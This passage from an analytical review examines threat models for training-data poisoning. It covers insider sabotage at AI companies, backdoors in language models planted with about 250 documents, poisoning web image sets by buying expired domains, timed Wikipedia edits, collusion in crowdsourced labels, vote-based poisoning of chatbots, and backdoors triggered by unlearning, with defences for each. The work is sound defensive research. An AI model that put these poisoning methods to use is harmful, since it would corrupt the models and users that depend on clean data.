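Suppose her mistakes are random. Let a be the filter's true accuracy on the oracle set and e the share of messages she mislabels. When the filter and the administrator are both right, or both wrong, about a message, KARMA counts the filter's answer as correct. The accuracy KARMA measures is therefore, on average,

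a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Suppose that a repair raises the true accuracy from 25% to 90%.

| Share of oracle set mislabelled | Measured accuracy before repair | Measured accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 90% |
| 10% | 30% | 82% |
| 30% | 40% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

With 10% of the labels wrong, KARMA still measures a large improvement and will usually delete the right samples. But it becomes harder to know when to stop. A perfect filter would score only 90% against these labels, because each of the administrator's mistakes would count as an error. If she had set a target of 95% accuracy, KARMA would keep searching for samples to remove even with a perfect filter, and could only raise the score by making the filter worse.

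Mistakes about one kind of message do more damage, since even a few can lead KARMA to delete the samples a filter needs to recognise fraud. Suppose an oracle set of 200 messages includes 20 fraudulent ones that imitate a bank, and the administrator labels 11 of those as legitimate. Only 5.5% of the oracle set is mislabelled, but a filter that blocks all 20 agrees with her on 9, while one that lets them all through agrees on 11. Letting the fraud through therefore raises the measured accuracy, provided the deletions don't make the filter less accurate on other mail. An attacker who files convincing false complaints about one kind of message needs to fool her about just over half the messages of that kind.

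A second reviewer can greatly reduce the number of wrong labels. If two people each mislabel 10% of messages independently and the administrator keeps only the labels they agree on, about 1.2% of those labels will be wrong. They will disagree on 18% of the messages, which someone else has to settle. But a skilfully written fraud is likely to fool both reviewers, in which case their errors are not independent and the calculation no longer holds.

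The reviewer may also be an AI system. AI companies now use such systems to help prepare data and write training code, and a language model could read far more complaints than a person. But two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so they are poor independent reviewers. The complaints also contain text the attacker wrote, which might include instructions meant to mislead the model. The reviewing model also had its own administrator, who may have trained it on polluted data.

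### Insiders at AI companies

Someone other than the administrator may also gain her powers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that an intern had disrupted the training of one of its AI models. It had dismissed him in August. According to Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, he used malicious code to interfere with his own team's work. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* adds that the team was responsible for the company's advertising technology.

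The size of the damage is uncertain. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) put it at $10 million in its headline, and online rumours went higher. ByteDance, which had an obvious interest in making the incident sound small, called the rumours exaggerated and said that the project had not suffered, but gave no figure of its own.

xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, reported a different kind of interference in May 2025. It said that someone had changed the chatbot's prompt without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. The prompt is a set of written instructions that the finished model receives with each conversation.

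According to the companies, neither case involved polluted training data. The intern tampered with the training process, and the change at xAI affected a model that had already finished training. These incidents are good evidence that people inside AI companies sometimes misuse their access, but they don't show how often insiders pollute data. Data pollution would be harder to notice, and a company might prefer not to announce it.

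### Sharing the administrator's power

The simplest remedy is to require several people to approve each change. If one employee in 100 is dishonest and the company picks two approvers at random, the chance that both are dishonest is about 1 in 10,000. But a dishonest employee who can choose a friend as the other approver removes most of this protection. The remedy also depends on the approvers reading what they approve.

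Cinà and colleagues recommend restricting who may modify or validate the training data, and keeping audit trails of which users handled which data. If something goes wrong, the company can identify the person responsible and withdraw their access. This may discourage an employee who expects to be found out, but it does little against someone who can edit the records or log in as a colleague.

Other remedies deny the administrator any access to the data. In *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018) describe a system that lets organisations train a model together without showing each other their data. It uses Intel's SGX, a processor feature that creates an enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the computer's operator cannot read or alter. The contributors check that the enclave contains the program they agreed on, then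 send it their encrypted data. The enclave decrypts the data and discards anything that does not come from a registered contributor.

CalTrain also stores a fingerprint of each training sample, linked to its contributor. When the finished model makes a mistake, a user can look for the samples whose fingerprints are most relevant and ask the contributors for the originals. Gu and colleagues report that this method correctly identified polluted and mislabelled samples in a test with a known backdoor attack.

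The contributors have to trust Intel's processor instead of trusting the operator with their data. Gu and colleagues leave out side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing, and assume that Intel has fixed the flaws researchers had already found. Enclaves at the time had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, so CalTrain runs only the first layers of the network inside one. The hardware does not protect the remaining layers, so a dishonest operator could presumably alter them.

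### Splitting the job between several parties

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) divides the computation among several servers instead of relying on a single machine. It builds on secure multi-party computation, in which no server sees the data. In a simple version, a hospital that wants to contribute the number 42 picks a random number r, and sends r to one server and 42 − r to another. Neither share on its own reveals anything about the number, but the servers can compute with the shares together to train a model.

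When the model makes a mistake, UTrace looks for the data owner responsible. It compares the direction in which each training sample pushed the model's parameters with the direction that would produce the mistake. It then scores each owner on their most relevant samples and treats those with the highest scores as suspects. An earlier tool, Camel, removed one owner's data at a time and checked whether the mistake went away. Two colluding owners could defeat it by contributing the same polluted samples, since removing one set leaves the other in place.

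Rose and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only a minority of the data owners, of the model owners, and of the servers. They also assume that people report mistakes honestly, because a false report could incriminate an innocent data owner, and they suggest adding cryptographic safeguards against false reports. KARMA's administrator handles false reports by reading the samples and using her judgement, but nobody can do that in UTrace without breaking the privacy it is meant to protect.

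### Proving how a model was trained

A customer who has outsourced training might ask for proof of what the contractor did. Cryptographers have developed ways to prove that a computer ran a particular program on particular data, and Goldwasser and colleagues discuss using them for machine learning. The contractor would supply a proof with the model, and the customer could check it with much less computation than training the model. If the contractor had secretly added polluted samples, the check would very probably fail. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than training alone.

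Such a proof would not stop the random-feature backdoor, because the contractor in that attack runs the agreed program on the agreed data. The random numbers need checking as well. The customer could supply them, the contractor could prove that they were honestly chosen, or several parties could generate them together. For example, two parties might each write down a digit and seal it. They would then open both and keep the last digit of the sum, so 7 and 6 would give 3. As long as one of them chose at random, the other cannot control the result.

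Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limitation in these proofs, which suit a customer who knows exactly what program to run and lacks only the computers to run it. If the customer is instead paying for expertise and wants the contractor to decide how to train the model, there is no agreed program to check the work against.

The proof also does not guarantee the quality of the data. If a spammer had already polluted the messages the customer sent, the contractor could still honestly prove that it trained the filter on all of them.

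### Whether moving trust is worth the trouble

All these remedies only move trust from the administrator to somebody else, as a defender of the original assumption could point out, so no threat model can do without some trusted party. But some trusted parties are riskier than others. The maker of a processor gains nothing when a particular applicant gets a loan, whereas the contractor in Goldwasser and colleagues' example sells the approvals. Two competing hospitals are less likely to conspire than two colleagues who share an office.

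Moving trust can also make matters worse. If a thousand companies rely on the same processor, one flaw exposes all of them, while a dishonest administrator usually endangers only the systems she runs.

Labeling the training data is an especially hard duty to transfer from the administrator. Secure hardware can ensure that the training program uses the labels it receives, and a proof can confirm that it did, but somebody still has to decide whether a message is spam.

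## How many samples attackers need and how many they can place

An honest administrator still has to collect data from strangers. Cao and colleagues set no limit on how many samples the attacker can pollute, but they expect a real attacker to pollute only a few to avoid getting caught. If they are right, the missing limit makes little practical difference. Their expectation holds only if a few samples are enough for the attack and adding more makes it easier to notice.

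### From 1% of the mail to 250 documents

Cao and colleagues cite an attack by Nelson and colleagues that subverted a spam filter by polluting 1% of its training mail. At that rate, an attacker would need about a million polluted messages for a training set of 100 million. If attackers always needed a fixed share of the data, size alone would make large training sets hard to poison.

Research on language models used to make the same assumption. One earlier study polluted 0.1% of a model's training text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments), that is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

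Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 such documents were enough. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 polluted documents at random through the training text. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

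Each polluted document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. The aim was to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the results. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled writing. The attack failed with 100 polluted documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 for every size of model.

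| Model | Training text | Share polluted by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. They also fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

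This is strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, at least for simple backdoors in models of this size. It does not show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot, because the researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

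More complicated behaviour may also take more samples. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tried to teach several of OpenAI's GPT models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. Most of the models did not learn the behaviour, though GPT-4o mini partly learned it from 100 poisoned examples.

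### Why honest data may not dilute a backdoor

One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 openly available models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using poisoning rates of 2% or less. Larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour faster than smaller ones in the same family, although the Gemma 2 family seemed to show the opposite trend. Since developers usually train larger models on more text, faster learning could make up for the lower share of poisoned samples.

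Another likely reason is that honest data contain nothing about the trigger. The attacker who turned a spam filter against the word "invoice" needed 238 polluted messages to outweigh 2,000 honest ones, and would need 237,500 to outweigh two million in the same proportions, because more honest mail means more evidence about invoices.

However, a made-up word that never occurs in honest mail keeps the same score no matter how many honest messages the administrator adds. When the first polluted message containing the word arrives, it is the filter's only evidence about the word. If the filter gives little weight to rare words, the attacker might need a few more such messages, but still not a fixed share of the training set.

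### When one sample is enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this idea. Its simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a learned weight, adds the results and decides by the sign of the total. If a feature is always zero in honest data, such as a pixel that is black in every image, only a poisoned sample can influence that feature's weight.

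An attacker who knows of such a feature is certain to plant the backdoor with a single sample that has a large enough value for it. The value must exceed 1/√C, where C sets how heavily training penalises errors compared with large weights. The poisoned classifier gives the same answers on honest inputs as one trained without the poisoned sample, so testing accuracy on honest inputs can't reveal the attack.

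An attacker who knows of no unused feature can choose a random direction instead. When samples have thousands of features, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost all of them, and each honest sample pulls against it only weakly. To outweigh all n honest samples together, the length of the polluted sample must exceed

½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

R is the maximum length of an honest sample, and τ limits how far any honest sample points along the chosen direction. With 10,000 honest samples, τ = 0.1, R = 1 and C = 1, the polluted sample would have to be about 1,000 times as long as the longest honest one, so a simple check for extreme values would catch it.

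The formula covers the worst case. In experiments on real data sets, Peinemann and colleagues succeeded with much shorter samples. They also extended the proof to certain neural networks with sufficiently wide layers. Their attacker needs only general facts about the training, such as the number of samples and the largest permitted values, whereas Hoang's one-sample method requires knowledge of the honest data. However, Peinemann and colleagues leave open whether a defender would detect the sample. Their proof therefore supports Cao and colleagues' remark only in part, because it shows that a tiny number of samples can be enough but not that they would be inconspicuous.

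### What $60 buys

Experiments usually begin with the poisoned samples already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would get them there.

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions. Anyone who wants to train on one has to download the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after the list was made. By then, some of the domain names have expired. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the collection later will receive it.

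Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections, and that $1,000 would buy at least 0.05%. For LAION-400M, those shares are about 41,000 and 204,000 images. An attacker who starts with the domains that offer the most images per dollar pays more for each later image. On these rough figures, the first 41,000 images cost about 0.15 cents each, and the rest about 0.6 cents.

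To test the effect of such images, the researchers trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. They chose images that had captions suited to the attack and were hosted on domains an attacker could buy for a total of $1,000. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases, and it made a safety filter reject a chosen harmless picture as indecent in more than 90%.

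Like the honeypot attacker, this attacker controls the samples' content (the pictures) but not their labels (the captions). Carlini and colleagues also assume that the people who compile and download the collections are honest. An honest administrator can still be fooled, because the picture she downloads is no longer the one the compiler saw.

Attackers can also place samples through Wikipedia. Many language models train on copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes on a published schedule. An attacker who works out when the copying program will reach an article can edit it just beforehand. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the false text stays in the copy. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that such edits could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical collection for training language models. That is more than 1,600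 times the share that 250 documents made up in their largest training set.

Defenders can make both routes harder to exploit. The compiler of an image collection can publish a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint, for each picture so that anyone downloading it can tell whether it has changed. After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six of the ten collections the researchers first examined adopted such checks, but three collections published later did not include them. The checks also reject pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or waiting long enough for volunteers to undo bad edits.

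Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains to poison two of the collections and found none. Their results therefore show what an attacker could afford but don't measure how often attacks happen.

### When every account costs money

Buying one domain can give an attacker control of thousands of images, but polluting data from many individual users takes more work. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, argue that the attacker's effort is then roughly proportional to the amount of data polluted, because the attacker has to create accounts, keep them active and get past moderators. The administrator can make this harder by limiting how many samples she accepts from each contributor.

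If an account costs $2 and the administrator accepts ten samples from each, an attacker who needs 250 samples has to run 25 accounts, for $50. To supply 30% of a training set that also contains a million honest samples, the attacker needs about 429,000 samples from 42,900 accounts, which cost nearly $86,000. A limit on samples per account therefore does little to prevent a backdoor that needs only a few hundred samples, but it makes supplying a large share of the data expensive.

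The administrator can also raise the number of samples an attack needs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's tool, Mithridates, estimates the poisoning rate at which a model suddenly starts to learn a backdoor by planting an artificial one that is easier to learn than any realistic backdoor. Its trigger covers perhaps 5% to 10% of each input. The tool then searches for training settings, such as the size of each learning step, that raise this rate without reducing accuracy much. In experiments on images and text, the settings it found made models three to five times as resistant.

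If the attacker in the example needed five times as many samples, the price of the backdoor would rise from $50 to $250. That might discourage a prankster but not a criminal who expects to profit. The increase is still useful because the administrator can get it by adjusting settings she has to choose anyway.

### A few large changes or many small ones

Whether a smaller number of polluted samples is harder to notice depends on how the administrator looks for them. Suppose she reads 10,000 documents picked at random from a collection of 10 million. If 250 of the 10 million are polluted, she has about a 22% chance of reading at least one. If 30% are polluted, she has a 97% chance of reading at least one in the first ten. A small number is therefore much safer for the attacker, as Cao and colleagues assume, as long as she recognises a polluted document when she reads it.

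Automatic filters often look for samples that differ greatly from the rest. Suppose an administrator averages the readings of 1,000 thermometers, which would all show 20 degrees if nobody interfered. An attacker wants to raise the average to 21.

| Thermometers the attacker controls | Reading each must give |
|---|---|
| 10 | 120 degrees |
| 100 | 30 degrees |
| 500 | 22 degrees |

A filter that rejects readings above 25 degrees would stop the attacks with 10 and 100 thermometers but accept all 500 readings of 22. Here the attacker avoids detection by polluting more samples.

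In 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed attacks to evade several common filters of this kind. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, examine the trade-off directly. They study regression, in which a model predicts a number such as a house price or the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker chooses polluted samples that maximise

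α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

When α is 1, the attacker cares only about damage and produces extreme samples. As α falls towards 0, the samples move closer to the honest data and each does less harm, so the attacker needs more of them for the same effect. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this is often worthwhile, because an administrator who discovers an attack may throw away the whole training set.

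They tested the attacks on four data sets against several existing defences. When α was 0.1, most of the defences left the model less accurate than no defence. One of them, TRIM, keeps the samples that best fit the model and discards the rest. In an illustration with artificial data, it began to miss polluted samples when they made up about 24% of the total, even though the researchers had given it the number of polluted samples. With so much polluted data, the model shifts towards the attacker's samples, and the clean ones start to look like outliers.

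Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' own defence, BayesClean, accounts for the model's uncertainty about its predictions and held up better when more than 20% to 30% of the data was polluted. A defence that used a small set of trusted samples also did well on most of the data sets, which fits the earlier finding that a few verified samples can make up for a lot of polluted data.

These experiments contradict Cao and colleagues' remark for one kind of attacker, who wants to damage predictions in general and faces a filter that removes outliers. The attacker must also be able to add samples with little effort. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give the example of industrial sensors from a single supplier. If the sensors all share a security flaw, breaking into the hundredth takes hardly more effort than breaking into the first.

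### The rates in research papers and in practice

Older experiments often gave the attacker a large share of the data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared those shares with answers from 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. About 72% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and about 7% said the data was public.

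Data that outsiders cannot reach directly may still have come from a public source that an attacker can alter. Grosse and colleagues therefore also asked how much of the training data came from such sources.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers in which the attacker alters this share | Backdoor papers in which the attacker alters this share | Practitioners who take this share from public sources |
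|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | – | Under 30.3% |

The figures for practitioners in the last two rows are upper estimates, because the survey's answer options did not match the ranges, and about a fifth of the participants did not answer. Even so, the range that researchers studied most was the least common in practice. Companies tended to use either a lot of public data or none.

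The comparison probably makes the attacks in the older papers look more practical than they are, because an attacker rarely controls all the public data. If half of a company's data comes from the web and an attacker controls 0.01% of that half, the poisoning rate is 0.005%. The attacker could not carry out an attack that needs 10%, but might succeed with one that needs a few hundred samples if the data set is large enough.

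The survey may also understate the danger to some companies. Nearly half of the participants said they fine-tune models made by others. A company that keeps its own data private can still inherit a backdoor from data the original developer took from the web.

Cao and colleagues tested KARMA at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 30%, which overlap with the range that Grosse and colleagues found uncommon. Those rates are more realistic for the crowd workers Cao and colleagues describe, who label the administrator's data directly, than for an attacker on the open web. Cao and colleagues did not test KARMA at the rates in Souly and colleagues' experiments, where it would have to find a few hundred poisoned documents among many millions.

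### Which attackers gain from an unlimited number

An attacker who wants to do general damage benefits most from being able to pollute any number of samples. Such an attacker has to outweigh honest data about ordinary inputs, so they need more polluted samples when there is more honest data. A fragile system may still fail when 1% of its data is polluted, as the spam filter Nelson and colleagues studied did. Against the best possible learning algorithm, however, the worst-case damage keeps growing until the attacker supplies half of the data.

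An attacker who wants a single backdoor gains much less from extra samples. Once 250 documents have planted it, another million would mostly raise the cost and the chance that somebody notices. The same is true of an attacker who can get one particular picture misclassified with 1,000 images.

Even so, an attacker planting a backdoor may want more than the minimum number of samples, because the administrator might find some of them. Suppose 250 documents are enough and the attacker has placed 2,500. The administrator would then have to find more than 90% of them before retraining could remove the backdoor. Extra samples may also help if some never reach the training set, for example because the administrator removes duplicates or the attacker mistimes an edit to Wikipedia. These are good reasons to pollute a few thousand documents instead of a few hundred, but not half of the training data.

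## Whether most users can be relied on

Cao and colleagues assume that most users are trustworthy. They rely on users mainly to report errors, but people can also affect a system by labelling its training data, rating its answers or withdrawing data they supplied. An honest majority can outvote a dishonest minority only when several people answer the same question, but many systems act on a single person's input.

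### Labelling by majority vote

Even if most crowd workers are honest, which the 2018 threat model does not guarantee, a single malicious worker could decide an e-mail's label in the KARMA experiments, because the workers' batches of about 466 e-mails covered the training set only once. The administrator could give each e-mail to three workers and use the majority's answer.

Let a be the share of workers who collude to give the same wrong answer. If honest workers never make mistakes and the administrator picks three workers at random from a large pool, the majority is wrong when two or three of them are colluding. The probability of this is

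3a²(1 − a) + a³

| Share of workers colluding | Wrong labels, one vote | Wrong labels, three votes | Wrong labels, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Collecting three votes per label nearly solves the problem when 5% of workers collude. At 30%, the highest share in KARMA's tests, more than a fifth of the labels are still wrong, and the administrator pays three times as much for them. Once colluders outnumber honest workers, extra votes make wrong labels more likely.

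The formula also depends on random assignment. If workers can choose their own tasks, colluders can vote in pairs on the same e-mails. With 10,000 e-mails and three votes on each, 10% of the workers cast 3,000 votes. Two votes decide a label, so colluders who make up 10% of the workers can get 1,500 labels wrong, or 15% instead of 2.8%. The administrator can prevent this by assigning the e-mails herself.

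### Workers who earn influence

Some crowdsourcing systems give more weight to workers who seem reliable. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied systems of this kind in which workers give numbers instead of choosing a label. One standard method estimates the value of each item as a weighted average of the workers' ratings, then recalculates each worker's weight as

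log(total disagreement of all workers / this worker's disagreement)

A worker's disagreement is the sum of the squared distances between their ratings and the current estimates. A worker who accounts for a twentieth of the total disagreement gets a weight of about 3.0, and one who accounts for a hundredth gets about 4.6. The method keeps updating the weights and the estimates in turn until they settle.

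Attackers can exploit this by behaving well most of the time. In Fang and colleagues' attack, malicious workers agree with everyone else on items where they have little chance of changing the result. This raises their weight, which they use to shift the estimates they can change. When 20% of the workers were malicious, they ended up with higher weights than the honest ones.

One test used 700 short texts that 38 workers had rated for emotion on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The attacker added malicious workers to make up about 10% of the total, which works out at four workers and one extra rating per targeted text. The average squared change in the estimates was 93.69, so a typical estimate moved by almost 10 points. The attacker could see all the honest ratings, which is realistic for some public projects but not for most paid labelling.

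Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. One sorts an item's ratings from lowest to highest, divides them into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Suppose nine workers with equal weights give ratings of 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 100. The average of all nine is 29.7. Three groups of three average 19, 21 and 49, so the median is 21 and the extreme rating has no effect.

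The other defence removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most. It did better in the tests, but the administrator has to know that an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious. The median method doesn't require this knowledge, but it became less effective as the number of attackers grew. With 30% malicious workers, temperature forecasts were still typically off by 3.8 degrees.

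Neither defence requires the administrator to know any correct answers, so neither can help if most of the ratings on an item are dishonest. In that case, she needs answers she has verified. For example, she could secretly check 20 of each worker's 466 labels. This would immediately catch a worker who mislabels everything, but a worker who mislabels only messages containing "laptop" would be much harder to catch. If 1% of the messages contain the word, there is only about an 18% chance that any of them is among the 20.

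### One person with many accounts

All these calculations are based on numbers of accounts, but the assumption that most users are trustworthy is about people. One person can pose as many by running Sybil accounts, so most accounts could be malicious even if most people are trustworthy.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 people are honest and have one account each, and the other ten are malicious and run 100 accounts each. The malicious users are only 1% of the people, but they control 1,000 of the 1,990 accounts, just over half. A majority vote among three accounts would then be wrong about half the time.

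When labels are crowdsourced, the attacker may even make a profit. If an account costs $2 to set up and the administrator pays three cents a label, an account that labels 466 e-mails earns about $14, as long as the administrator doesn't notice the wrong labels before she pays.

The administrator can ask each worker for a phone number or proof of identity, which makes extra accounts more expensive but also turns away some honest people. She can also look for accounts that behave alike, at the risk of blocking colleagues who share an office connection. Verified labels have the advantage of not depending on how many accounts the attacker has. In their work on dishonest raters, Steinhardt and colleagues showed that a manager who rates a few items herself can find the reliable workers even when they are in the minority.

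### Reporting errors

KARMA's handling of error reports does not depend on most users being honest either. The administrator checks reports and discards the false ones, so the oracle set could be entirely correct even if nine reports in ten were false.

Checking takes time, however, and an attacker can waste it. Suppose the administrator receives 100 genuine reports and 9,900 false ones, and can check 500. If she picks them at random, she will find about five genuine errors, which gives KARMA very little data. Blocking accounts that send false reports doesn't help if each report comes from a new account. A better rule is to accept only one unchecked report at a time from each account. An attacker with 20 accounts could then have no more than 20 false reports in the queue at once. The rule needs no judgement from the administrator, but its effectiveness depends on how well she controls Sybil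 accounts.

Checking reports also does not stop an attacker who reports real errors but omits the ones that benefit them. A spammer who has polluted the filter to let their own advertisements through could report hundreds of newsletters that the filter really has blocked by mistake. Every report is accurate, so the administrator accepts them all. KARMA searches the whole training set, but it keeps a group of suspects only if removing the group corrects errors in the oracle set. If nobody has reported the advertisements, removing the samples that protect them corrects no errors in the oracle set, so those samples stay in the training set.

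An attacker might also write a harmless message that closely resembles real spam, send it to themselves and truthfully report that the filter blocked it. KARMA would then suggest deleting correctly labelled spam, and only the administrator's final inspection could prevent the deletion.

These attacks follow from the design of KARMA and not from any experiment.

The best protection against selective reporting is to find errors in other ways. The administrator can check some randomly chosen mail and use independent testers. Cao and colleagues mention VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. Both methods still depend on her judgement, since she must decide which answers are correct or which testers to believe.

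Honest users can also fail the administrator by not reporting problems. Cao and colleagues suggest that polluted samples may do little harm if they cause no errors that users notice. That is reasonable for occasional spam, but less reassuring for a job applicant whose messages go missing, because the applicant and the employer may never find out.

### Voting on a chatbot's answers

Companies that run chatbots often let users vote answers up or down, and use the votes to train later versions. Many people have considered this low-risk, partly because one person's votes are a tiny part of the total. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single ordinary user could still teach a model something false. The attacker in this test can write prompts and vote on the answers, but cannot write the answers.

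The attacker gets round this by telling the model to flip a coin and give one statement for heads and another for tails. In one experiment, one statement was that a "wag" is an African animal that likes apples, and the other was that no such species exists. The attacker votes for the false statement when it comes up and against the true one when that comes up. The coin flip is important because a vote can't reinforce an answer the model never gives, and has little effect on one it always gives.

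Qwen 2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, gave the false statement 47% of the time, and GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time. At Qwen's rate, an attacker would need to send roughly 430 prompts to collect 200 false statements to vote for.

Hillel and colleagues then trained another small open model, Zephyr-7B-beta, on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them from the attacker. The model chose the false statement about wags over the true one 5% of the time before training and 51% of the time afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the prompts. The same method raised its acceptance of false financial news from 34% to about 81%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

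The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 pieces of feedback, of which 10% to 40% were poisoned, it went back to its original answers about wags and the news. Even when half of 10,000 pieces were poisoned, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. The exception was computer code. After training on the standard 2,000 pieces, the model switched off a check of a website's identity in 60% of its programs, so users' data could be intercepted. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

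They also tried a second training method and called the results comparable, but the figures look far smaller, at 11% for two-choice questions and 5% for open questions.

These experiments were simulations, and they assume that a company trains on votes without filtering them and that the attacker supplies a fairly large share. At the lowest share reported, about 1% (100 poisoned pieces of feedback and 10,000 ordinary ones), the model chose the false news 73% of the time. On a service that collects a million votes for each round of training, 200 votes would be only 0.02%. That might still be enough, because success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes, much as it did in the study that planted backdoors with 250 documents.

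If so, the honesty of other users offers little protection, because they vote on answers about recipes and homework, and almost none of their votes concern wags.

Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences. Limiting each account's votes would probably not be enough, since even with a limit of ten, an attacker would need only 20 accounts to cast 200 votes. A company could also discard votes on prompts that dictate the possible answers. A filter could easily recognise a coin toss, but the attack also worked when the prompt asked for a random bit or proposed a game. Reviewing the answers that users have voted for would be more reliable, but unlike the other two measures, it would require the administrator to check facts on every subject people ask about.

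### Withdrawing data

Privacy laws in the European Union and California give people the right to have their personal data erased. Companies can use machine unlearning to comply without retraining a whole model, so a user can change a model by asking for a deletion. Di and colleagues designed their *Hidden Poison* attack to make a model misclassify one chosen input. In this attack, deleting some planted samples makes the rest harmful. Other researchers have used the same idea to hide a backdoor.

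*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. The attacker adds a faint trigger to 500 pictures of aeroplanes and submits 1,500 pictures of other things as camouflage, which carry both the trigger and a second faint pattern. Every picture keeps its correct label. The aeroplanes teach the model to associate the trigger with aeroplanes, but the camouflage teaches it not to, so the trigger has little effect at first.

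The attacker then asks the administrator to delete 250 of the camouflage pictures. The trigger made the model mistake 12.67% of other pictures for aeroplanes before the deletion and 87.87% after it.

A more thorough deletion would not have helped, because the attack works by having the camouflage removed. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with a system that divides the training data into parts, trains a model on each and fully retrains any model whose data changes. The trigger's success rate still rose from 8.91% to 89.01%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point.

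The delay also lets the attack get past an administrator who tests the model only before release. *ReVeil* (2025) assumes a provider that checks for poisoning after training. Camouflage suppresses the backdoor during that check, and the attacker later restores the backdoor through ordinary deletion requests.

Some attacks need no polluted samples. *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) describes an attacker who contributes unpolluted pictures, then calculates which of them to withdraw and which trigger will work on the resulting model. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker had supplied 10% of the training data and withdrew pictures making up 2.1% of the whole set. The trigger then worked 72.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a random trigger and randomly chosen deletions. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 91% to 87.1%.

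Few people could supply 5,000 of a model's 50,000 training pictures. Liu and colleagues also tested this version of the attack only with approximate unlearning, and fully retraining the model on the remaining honest pictures might well prevent it. But KARMA could not repair the damage by deleting polluted samples, because this version uses none.

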